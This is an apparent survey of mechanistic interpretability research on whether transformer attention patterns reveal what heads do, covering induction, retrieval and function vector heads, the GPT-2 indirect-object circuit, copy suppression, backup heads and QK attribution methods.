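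Researchers identified induction heads by testing for two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. In *prefix matching*, a property of the attention pattern, the head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. In *copying*, a property of the output, the head makes the token it attends to more likely to be predicted next. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on memorised phrases.

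Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, the amount by which context improved prediction rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change, as expected, because an ordinary induction head needs a head in an earlier layer to record the preceding token.

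The change also produced the errors that induction heads should cause. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at finishing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier.

The researchers then altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the job of two. They let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one, with a learned proportion σ(α):

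kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

If induction heads cause the improvement, one-layer models should now show it, and deeper models might show it earlier. Both happened.

The strongest evidence came from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement from context. In small models with MLP layers, removing them clearly reduced the improvement, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main cause. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models. They also had only about 15 training snapshots of the large models, and other combinations of heads could have formed in the same window. They rated their evidence that induction heads produce most of the improvement in large models as medium and correlational.

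Later experiments extended the ablation evidence to somewhat larger models, at least for predicting patterned sequences. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters left them predicting artificial sequences no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

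Some heads in large models also passed the random-token tests but did something less literal on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues found one in a 13-billion-parameter model that attended to the corresponding word in another language while the model translated. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, so it attended to the right word but often didn't directly raise the probability of the correct one. They guess that later layers process the head's output further, but we can't confirm this from the heat map.

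### Heads chosen by pattern and heads chosen by effect

"In-context learning" also commonly means learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads are responsible for this kind of learning too. They compared two ways of choosing heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

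The first was an induction score, calculated from attention weights on repeated random tokens. The second ignored attention. The researchers gave a model examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrated it. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on properly labelled examples, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became:

S(head) = P(correct answer | output replaced) − P(correct answer)

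Heads with high scores are called *function vector heads*, because their outputs carry a compact representation of the task. The top 2% of heads on each measure didn't overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the two scores were related, since function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of heads.

That relationship could easily have misled earlier researchers, because removing the heads with the highest induction scores did reduce accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. But when Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

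The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads because the researchers selected them for their effect on the same kind of task, though they used different tasks for the final test. The result was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

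So the induction pattern was good evidence that a head helps the model use repetition in a text. It didn't show that the head helps the model learn a task from examples, even though researchers had used the same name for both abilities.

A head's pattern can also change during training. Many function vector heads first had high induction scores, which later declined. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000.

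Researchers can find heads that affect a model's answers by intervening on them, without using attention patterns. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols and searched for heads through which the symbol counts affected the answer. Removing eight of these heads reduced accuracy on questions about written reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. However, the search required many interventions and didn't show where the heads had attended.

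### Retrieval heads

To find the heads that fetch facts from a long text, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used a "needle in a haystack" test. They inserted a sentence into unrelated text, such as a tip that visitors to San Francisco should have a sandwich in Dolores Park, and asked the model about it. A head earned credit for a token in the needle if its largest attention weight was on that token at the moment the model generated the same token. The head's *retrieval score* was

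retrieval score = number of needle tokens credited to the head / number of tokens in the needle

Each head's score was its average over about 600 tests per model, for models from four families. Only about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero.

When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on new needle tests. Masking random heads had a much weaker effect. With some of the retrieval heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich but not the park, and with all of them masked, it produced a fluent but invented answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

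A heat map of retrieval heads' attention can also help distinguish two kinds of failure in a model with no heads masked. When the model invented an answer, these heads mostly attended to the first token, the attention sink. When it answered with the wrong part of the text, they were active but attended to the wrong place.

Masking retrieval heads also lowered Mistral-7B's score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. The masking hurt reasoning when the model wrote out intermediate steps, which requires looking back at the question and earlier steps. It made little difference when the model answered immediately, probably because the model then relied mainly on knowledge stored in its parameters.

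Researchers have since confirmed the basic result on other models and tasks. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) ranked heads in a Qwen and a Gemma model by retrieval score and removed the top ones, using random heads from the same layers as controls.

| Task | Model | Heads removed | Accuracy without top heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a numbered record | Qwen | 128 | 10.9% | 98.1% |
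| Finding a numbered record | Gemma | 8 | 44.7% | 87.9% |
| Counting items in a category | Qwen | 128 | 16.5% | 91.3% |
| Counting items in a category | Gemma | 8 | 17.6% | 53.6% |

Retrieval heads detected in shorter texts also matter in much longer ones. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, masking heads detected at about 8,000 tokens reduced a vision-language model's accuracy on texts of more than 100,000 tokens to 0% for retrieving images and 9.1% for retrieving text.

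Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used a simpler detector that only checks how often a head's largest weight falls on the needle when the model is about to answer. Masking the 87 heads it found in OLMo-2-7B reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. A second detector follows attention while the model writes out the answer. Of the heads that either detector picked, only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B were picked by both. Researchers can reliably use attention to find a group of heads that the model needs, but which heads are in that group depends on the detector.

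Bayram also studied how these heads locate the needle. Most current models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, and some dimensions rotate quickly from token to token while others rotate slowly. Setting the 32 slowest of the 128 dimensions to zero in the retrieval heads cut recall from 1.00 to 0.18. Doing the same to 32 random dimensions cut it only to 0.98. Attention patterns had identified the heads, but this intervention was needed to show which part of the query–key comparison they relied on.

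The original score counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, such as when the model paraphrases a passage. It also cites evidence that heads found by testing for copying don't transfer well between subject areas.

### Adding attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya tried increasing attention instead of removing it. They were testing the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay context along a sentence, with each one influencing a limited stretch of text. If so, more attention to these function tokens might help a model keep track of earlier words. They added a constant δ to the score of every function token before the softmax:

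a′ᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(sᵢⱼ + Bⱼ),  where Bⱼ = δ for function tokens and 0 for all others

With δ = 2, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Predictions barely benefited:

| Model | Random seeds | Effect on prediction from context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
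| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at longer ones, about zero overall |

Each LLaMA result comes from only two seeds, and Dangal and Shakya treat the harm to the larger model as preliminary. They also confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90.

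A more basic limitation is that the tests applied the same bias to every head in every layer. The extra attention may help some heads, which use function tokens to carry context, and interfere with others, so the two effects could cancel. The averages also don't show how much each head changed. A bias of 2 multiplies a function token's odds against an ordinary token by e², or about 7.4, so a rise of only 16–24% suggests that many function tokens were competing with each other or that the change was very uneven across heads. By contrast, *DySCO* (2026), which also rescales attention while a model generates text, uses selected retrieval heads.

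The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that these models would not do better if they attended more to function tokens in general, but it provides no evidence about what any individual head does with those tokens.

Dangal and Shakya also argue that the speed at which average attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their main comparison doesn't support this. At 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 89.7% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 81.7% in OPT-1.3B. In a test that required ranking the right name above three distractors, LLaMA succeeded in 58.5% of trials and OPT in 84.0%. LLaMA's attention faded more and its retrieval was worse, as one would expect if fading did predict retrieval.

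Another comparison in their data better supports the same conclusion. Both models succeeded in only about 36% of trials when the fact was 10 tokens back and did better at 80 tokens, even though average attention was much lower there. But the spacing between the facts grew with the distance, which may account for some of the improvement.

### The elliptic-curve transformer

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers to tell whether an elliptic curve has *rank* 0 or 1. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, which has finitely many solutions in fractions if the rank is 0 and infinitely many if it is 1. The models reached about 99% accuracy from a list of 128 numbers, a₁ to a₁₂₈. At a prime position p, aₚ depends on how many solutions the equation has modulo p, and the numbers at the other positions follow from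 those at the primes.

The models' attention reflected this structure, since in 198 of the 200 first-layer heads, the token used for classification attended more to prime positions than to other positions. A reader of the heat maps would conclude that the models rely mainly on the primes, and Konda's interventions broadly supported this conclusion. He copied the vector at one position from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve and measured how much of the difference in output this restored. Seven of the ten positions with the largest effects were prime.

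The heat map was much worse at showing which primes mattered most. For a representative model, the table compares the patching effects with the attention in one first-layer head:

| Input | Attention weight | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| a₁₁ | 0.101 | below 0.01 |
| a₁₃ | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| a₇ | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| a₁₇ | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| a₁₉ | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| a₃₁ | below 0.01 | 0.034 |

This head's attention pattern was misleading as a ranking of input importance, because the most influential input received less than 1% of the attention and the input with the most attention had almost no effect.

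The mismatch may have benign explanations. The first layer has three other heads, which may attend more to a₃₁, and the table leaves out the value vectors. The effects are also all small. Even a₃₁ restored only 3.4% of the difference, because the evidence is spread over many inputs.

Konda also found that the model's most discriminating neuron weights the primes almost exactly in the order of a known formula, which multiplies each aₚ by log(p)/p. Both the formula and the attention head give 11 more weight than 31, so the patching results are surprising on Konda's own account of the model. The attention pattern may be a better guide than the table suggests.

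In a related experiment on attention over layers, the weights did not match the effects of removing what they pointed to. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) studied a model in which softmax weights set how much each layer reads from earlier blocks of layers, instead of the blocks' outputs being added up. In the MLP layers, the current block received 60% of the weight, the original token embeddings 23%, and the most recently completed block 8.5%. Cutting off the embeddings lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 6.38, while cutting off the current block lowered it by 1.25. Removing the most recently completed block had no detectable effect.

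### Attention flow through reasoning steps

Averaged attention did better in an experiment on reasoning. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, wanted to find the tokens in a written solution that carry information from the question to the answer. They averaged attention over heads and layers to get a weight W_{ik} for how much each later token k draws on token i. They then computed how much of each token's influence can reach the answer:

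h(i) = Σₖ W_{ik} h(k)

Each token passes its influence on to later tokens in proportion to W_{ik} h(k). Suppose later tokens B and C draw on token A with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If the answer draws on B but nothing draws on C, then h(C) is zero and all of A's influence goes through B. The method thus ignores attention from tokens that the answer doesn't draw on, directly or indirectly.

The tokens with the most flow were mostly punctuation, line breaks, mathematical operators and recurring variable names. To test their importance, Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20% of the tokens while Qwen3-4B regenerated its solutions to school mathematics problems:

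| Tokens blocked | Answers that changed | Answers that switched between correct and incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The ranking predicted the damage well, but the test's design made this likely. The researchers selected tokens that much of the model's attention passed through, then blocked attention to them. Blocking the highest-flow group therefore removed more attention than blocking the other groups, whether or not its tokens carried any particular step of the reasoning. A fairer control would block tokens that receive the same total attention but have little flow to the answer.

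Dong and colleagues did compare flow with raw attention in a different experiment, where they gave selected tokens extra weight during reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B with short solutions, average accuracy on mathematics problems was 37.1% with ordinary training, 37.2% with tokens selected at random, 38.6% with tokens selected by raw attention and 39.4% with tokens selected by flow. Selecting by raw attention gave about two thirds of the gain from selecting by flow. The researchers claim only that attention contains a useful signal about where information goes, not that it fully explains the model's reasoning.

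These results on punctuation are compatible with Dangal and Shakya's, because a model can depend on the information stored at a comma without benefiting from more attention to it.

### When the pattern predicted the result

The clearest successes involve copying. When a head copies what it reads, its output depends mostly on where it attends, so its attention pattern describes nearly everything the head does. Most of these tests also had a known right answer. In a needle test, only one place in the text contains the fact, and researchers can check whether a head attends there. The retrieval heads meet the standard for decisive evidence about as well as any case could, since researchers used attention to identify a few percent of the heads and then confirmed through interventions that the models needed them. The elliptic-curve models had no single place to attend to, because every prime contributes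 a little to the answer.

The reasoning experiment shows that attention averaged over heads can still be informative. But averaging hides which heads use the information, and researchers need to know that before redirecting attention.

A more precise prediction isn't necessarily more likely to be right. The specific error predicted from induction heads on "Mrs Potter" did occur, and that prediction followed from a rule that specified both where the head attends and what it writes. Predictions from attention in the elliptic-curve model assumed that a larger weight means a larger effect, and they were right about primes in general but apparently wrong about individual ones.

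Results also depend on how many heads a test changes. Wu and colleagues found that weaker retrieval heads could still recover part of the needle after the strongest were removed, and Bayram found that intervening on too few heads can hide a real effect. Timkey and Linzen changed only four heads in GPT-2, so their result may have been modest because other heads also track subjects, not because these four don't matter.

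## Circuit case studies: what the patterns contributed

Attention patterns have been most reliable for heads that copy what they read. Circuit studies are a harder test of these patterns because they have to account for every head that takes part in a task, including heads that suppress tokens or pass on their positions. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known circuit study, traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

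The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Listing the names and discarding the one that occurs twice is enough to find it. GPT-2 small scored the indirect object higher than the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Wang and colleagues measured the gap by the *logit difference*, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before the softmax. It averaged 3.56.

### Working backwards from the answer

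The researchers searched for the circuit with a form of activation patching called *path patching*. For each sentence, they made a copy with three unrelated names. They ran the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on the copy. They let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the final scores or another head's queries, by keeping the other heads along the way at their original outputs. If the logit difference fell, the destination had been using information about the names from that head.

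They began at the final scores and repeated this step back towards the input. They looked at a head's attention pattern only after patching had shown that the head mattered, and for some classes they then tested what its OV circuit wrote. The search produced 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Main attention | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
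| Negative name movers | 2 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | From the final "to" to one or both names | Replace the name movers after their removal |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
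| Induction heads | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Supply the same signal by another route |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | Let the induction heads find "went" |

### Heads that write the answer

Five heads had large direct effects on the final scores. Patching three of them lowered the logit difference, and patching the other two raised it.

The first three heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, so Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. Two tests supported the guess. Across 500 sentences, a head's attention to a name correlated above 0.81 with how strongly it wrote that name into the output. The researchers then bypassed attention and passed each name's vector straight through the head's OV circuit. For over 95% of the names, the name was among the five tokens the circuit promoted most, compared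 with less than 20% for an average head.

The two heads with the opposite effect, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10, also attend to "Mary", but their OV circuits write the name with the opposite sign. When the researchers reversed the sign of these circuits and repeated the copying test, the heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

The name movers and the negative name movers have similar attention patterns on this task, even though the first class supports "Mary" and the second opposes it. A reader who counted attention to "Mary" as support for "Mary" would be wrong about two of the five heads, but would still be right that the heads move information from "Mary" and affect the answer. The heat map can't show the direction of that effect because attention patterns come from the QK circuit alone.

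### Heads that steer the name movers

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that mattered, because patching them lowered the logit difference. When they patched all four at once, the name movers gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This change in the attention pattern was the outcome of the experiment, and it showed what the four heads did.

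The four heads' own patterns are less helpful. The heads attend from "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Their output carries the name "John", as one might guess from this pattern, but it also contains the position of the *first* "John", which turned out to matter more.

To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Reversing only the position signal moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". Replacing only the name signal with one for an unrelated name lowered it to 2.45. The following formula fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

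logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 if the two names are swapped.

To find how information about the first "John" reached the second, the researchers patched into the values that the S-inhibition heads read at the second "John". This identified four more heads, which the researchers divided into two pairs by their attention patterns. One pair attends to the first "John", and the other attends to "went", the word after it. On random tokens repeated in the same order, the first pair again attended to the earlier copy of the current token, and the second pair to the token after that copy.

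The second pair are induction heads, which would normally make the model more likely to predict "went". In this circuit, later heads use their output as information about position. Replacing the outputs of both pairs with ones carrying a different position signal reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads had their typical attention pattern, but the usual description of their contribution didn't apply here. Wang and colleagues didn't establish how these heads encode position and left out some checks on both pairs for lack of time.

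Three other heads had patterns too weak or blurred to stand out in a heat map. One, head 5.8, gave "went" less than 0.1 of its attention. The researchers included these heads because patching showed that they influence the S-inhibition heads' keys.

Wang and colleagues' account, that the model finds the answer by rejecting repeated names, also predicted that repeating "Mary" would cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Similar sentences about "John" lowered the rate to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

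### Before or after "and"

Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Adding text at the start of the prompt had barely changed the logit difference, which suggested that absolute position didn't matter.

Researchers later reanalysed the circuit with *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In layer 5, which contains one of the main induction heads, three features had a substantial effect on the answer. Two seemed to represent a repeated name that had earlier come before "and", and the third seemed to represent one that had earlier come after it. The model apparently tracks which side of "and" the repeated name was on, which is enough to tell the two names apart in these sentences.

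The researchers tested this without using the features. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from prompts that had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two occurrences. The replacements preserved about 93% of the logit difference, measured against setting the outputs to zero. Outputs from a prompt that differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and" preserved about 43%. This is evidence against the outputs encoding the distance between the two occurrences, since changing that distance had little effect and changing the word while keeping the distance fixed had a large one.

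This wasn't apparent from the induction head's pattern, because it looks like ordinary induction whichever name comes first. In hindsight, the heat maps contained a clue. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John…", the head attends directly to the word that matters, "and", because it follows the first "John". The label "induction" made this easy to overlook.

The reanalysis also showed that the name "S-inhibition" is too narrow. If the repeated name came after "and", the signal from these heads lowers the name movers' attention to the name after "and". If the repeated name came before "and", the signal partly raises attention to the name after "and", which is then the correct answer. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in the attention scores the researchers examined on this path. They couldn't trace the whole circuit because their autoencoders for the later layers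 lost too much of the information the task needs.

### Copy suppression

The negative name movers remained puzzling, since they seemed to work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge, so that it loses less when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general job:

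1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head's query at "and" contains this prediction, and it matches the key at the earlier "love".
3. The head attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 finds the earlier "Mary" and suppresses that prediction. The name movers attend to "Mary" mainly because other heads steer them away from "John", whereas head 10.7 attends to "Mary" because the model is about to predict it.

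McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to test both what it attends to and what it suppresses. They built a query from each vocabulary token's output direction, and for 95.72% of tokens, the best-matching key belonged to the same token. When the head attended only to a given token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 84.70% of cases.

They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. The head could read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and it could only lower the score of the token it read. This version preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. Restricting only where the head could read preserved 95.2%, and restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%, so the explanation is more complete for the head's attention than for its output. The explanation doesn't predict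 exactly when or how strongly the head will act.

Copy suppression is also consistent with hedging. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues don't claim that the head formed to hedge, since it could have formed to correct indiscriminate copying by earlier layers.

Further training on the task strengthened the negative heads along with the others. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences, and three passes through the data raised the average logit difference to 11.56. Copy suppression would predict some of the increase in the negative heads' strength, because the more confidently the model predicts "Mary", the more there is to suppress. Chhabra and colleagues also improved the original model's performance by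 copying in the attention patterns of the fine-tuned heads, so part of what the heads had learned was which tokens to attend to.

### Backup heads

To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three at once with averages from sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to supply the answer. They labelled eight of these heads *backup name movers*, choosing the ones with the largest direct effects that did not already belong to another class. Four of the eight behaved much like name movers, and two attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both.

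Both negative heads and backup heads compensated for the removed name movers. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution changed after the removal, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. These heads had less of a prediction to suppress, so they attended less to "Mary" and lowered its score less. The backup heads also favored the answer "Mary", but they did so by attending more to it and raising its score more.

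It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the output direction for "Mary" from the change in the name movers' signal, most of the backup heads still reacted about as strongly, so some other part of that signal must control them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that such components switch on when others fail. They varied the strength λ of a component's signal instead of only removing it. At λ = 1 the model runs normally, at λ = 0 the signal no longer favours either answer, and at λ = −1 it favours the wrong one. Within this range, they model the contribution E of a later component as a straight line:

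E = own + γλ

Suppose a head has an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope γ of −0.4. It contributes 0.1 in the normal model, where the other signal is 1, and 0.5 when that signal is removed. In an ablation experiment, the head would look like a nearly inactive backup that became active only after the ablation, although the same negative coupling was present before it.

Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in the indirect-object circuit followed such a line, all with negative slopes. McDougall and colleagues' analysis of the weights supports this view, since it found links through which name movers reduce the backup heads' attention to names in the intact model. But the other three heads didn't fit, and the line describes how a head's contribution changes without explaining how the head computes it.

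Compensation makes it hard to judge whether the circuit is complete. On its own, the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's score, so a good score doesn't show that a circuit includes every head that matters. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the two. They searched for sets of heads that would expose a difference and found some whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. This shows that the circuit is incomplete, but the researchers couldn't interpret those sets well enough to identify what is missing.

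### Attribution graphs with fixed attention

Later work built circuits from features instead of whole heads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced *attribution graphs* in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to show how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the output. They replaced the model's MLP layers with more interpretable features and held the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt. The direct effects between features are then linear, so each feature's input is a sum of separate contributions. Elhage and colleagues had fixed attention patterns for the same reason in 2021.

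The graphs show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph led from "Sally" straight to the prediction "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" because of features on the tokens of option B, but not how the model recognised that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which fixed attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

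In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the core remaining problem is explaining why models attend where they do. They also found signs that a single head may be the wrong unit to study. They trained features to reproduce the output of an attention layer. When each feature could use only one head, reaching the same accuracy took two to four times as many active features, and the features were harder to interpret.

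### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues addressed the missing step with *QK attribution*. The method relies on the fact that an attention score is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in the vector at each position when the other vector is fixed:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ / √d

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector at each position as a sum of features, a constant bias b and an error e that the features miss:

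xᵢ = Σₘ fₘ uₘ + b + eᵢ

xⱼ = Σₙ gₙ uₙ + b + eⱼ

Here uₘ is the direction of feature m, fₘ is how active it is at the reading position, and gₙ is how active feature n is at the position read. Substituting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives

sᵢⱼ = (1/√d) Σₘ Σₙ fₘ gₙ (uₘ W_Q W_Kᵀ uₙᵀ) + terms containing b or e

Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features. The bracketed expression depends only on the model and autoencoder weights, while the activations fₘ and gₙ depend on the text. The terms add up exactly to the score, so researchers can list the largest ones and see how much of the score they leave out.

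The method also has to identify which heads to examine. For a link from a source feature s to a target feature t, Kamath and colleagues calculate each head's *loading*:

loading = aᵢⱼ × fₛ fₜ × (uₛ W_V W_O uₜᵀ)

A head gets a large loading only if it attends to the source position and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. The formula still includes the attention weight, but multiplies it by a term for the head's output, which a heat map does not show.

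This method identified the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature that the model needed to repeat "Sally". In a longer version of that text, about "Aunt Mary Sue", the model attended from the second "Mary" to "Sue" for two reasons. A "Mary" feature matched a "token after 'Mary'" feature at "Sue", and features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The two kinds of feature did not interact strongly, so the attention score was the sum of two largely independent rules, which the attention weight alone does not reveal.

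#### The multiple-choice case

For the question about World War II, the loadings pointed to a fairly small set of heads. On the key side, features for a correct answer raised the scores of the tokens in option B. These features interacted with the constant bias in the query, which suggests a general tendency to attend to correct answers. They also interacted with features that indicate a multiple-choice answer is due.

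Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and, in further tests, also adding them to option A or C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism. However, reconstruction errors hid how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct, so the explanation is missing that step. The heads may also do something broader than answer multiple-choice questions, as Luger and colleagues suspect of the answer-selection head.

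#### When the choice of head carries the answer

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model two yes-or-no questions, whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

In both cases, similar features on the "banana" token contributed to the answer, but through different heads. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and its output led to "Yes", while another set did so when they didn't match, and its output led to "No". The comparison took place in the QK circuits, so a graph with fixed attention leaves it out.

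When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both sets of heads, the first set attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one head also reversed the answer. The same heads seemed to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23. Comparing the heat maps for a true and a false statement would reveal a relevant difference if the researcher already knew which heads to look at.

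In another example, the model gave the French for "big" as the opposite of "petit". Suppressing the "opposite" features in the queries made it produce synonyms of "petit" instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces a similar antonym task in a model trained further to make its attention sparse. According to the paper, the heads attend to a position because it carries features for "large" and "opposite", and their OV circuits change "large" to "small".

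#### What the method leaves out

QK attribution explains an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the scores of the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can calculate these negative contributions, but they have to look for the important ones by hand.

Other heads can compensate for an intervention, as they do in GPT-2 and probably did in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. A test on one or two heads could therefore fail even if the explanation of those heads is right.

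The results also depend on the dictionary of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) avoids autoencoders by comparing queries with two sets of keys, one that shares a chosen property with the query and one that doesn't. The two sets are otherwise the same on average, so the difference between their query–key products isolates the directions the head uses to match that property. In a small trained head with two known properties, swapping those directions between two keys moved all of the attention from one position to the other, while swapping random directions moved much less.

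Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, where it found directions for categories of objects. The method requires researchers to choose the property in advance, so it can't discover one they haven't thought of. In the small head, it failed to recover the right number of directions when the two properties needed more dimensions than the head had.

### Steps that depended on the patterns

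In the indirect-object study, path patching identified the important heads, and tests of the OV circuit showed that the name movers and negative name movers write in opposite directions. Neither step required attention patterns. At their simplest, the patterns from a single run showed where each head reads. Patching every head at every position in a 15-token sentence would take about 2,000 experiments, since GPT-2 small has 144 heads. That is practical for a model of this size, but much less so for a large model and a long text.

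The patterns were harder to replace when researchers needed to distinguish heads with similar effects. Patching showed that both the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads. The heat maps immediately showed that the two groups work by different mechanisms. The induction mechanism implied that there should also be previous-token heads, which the researchers then found by patching.

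The discovery of what the S-inhibition heads do is the strongest case for calling the attention patterns decisive. Without the patterns, patching into the name movers' queries would still have shown that the S-inhibition heads matter, but the researchers would have seen only that the answer changed. They would have had to infer that the name movers had started reading from a different name.

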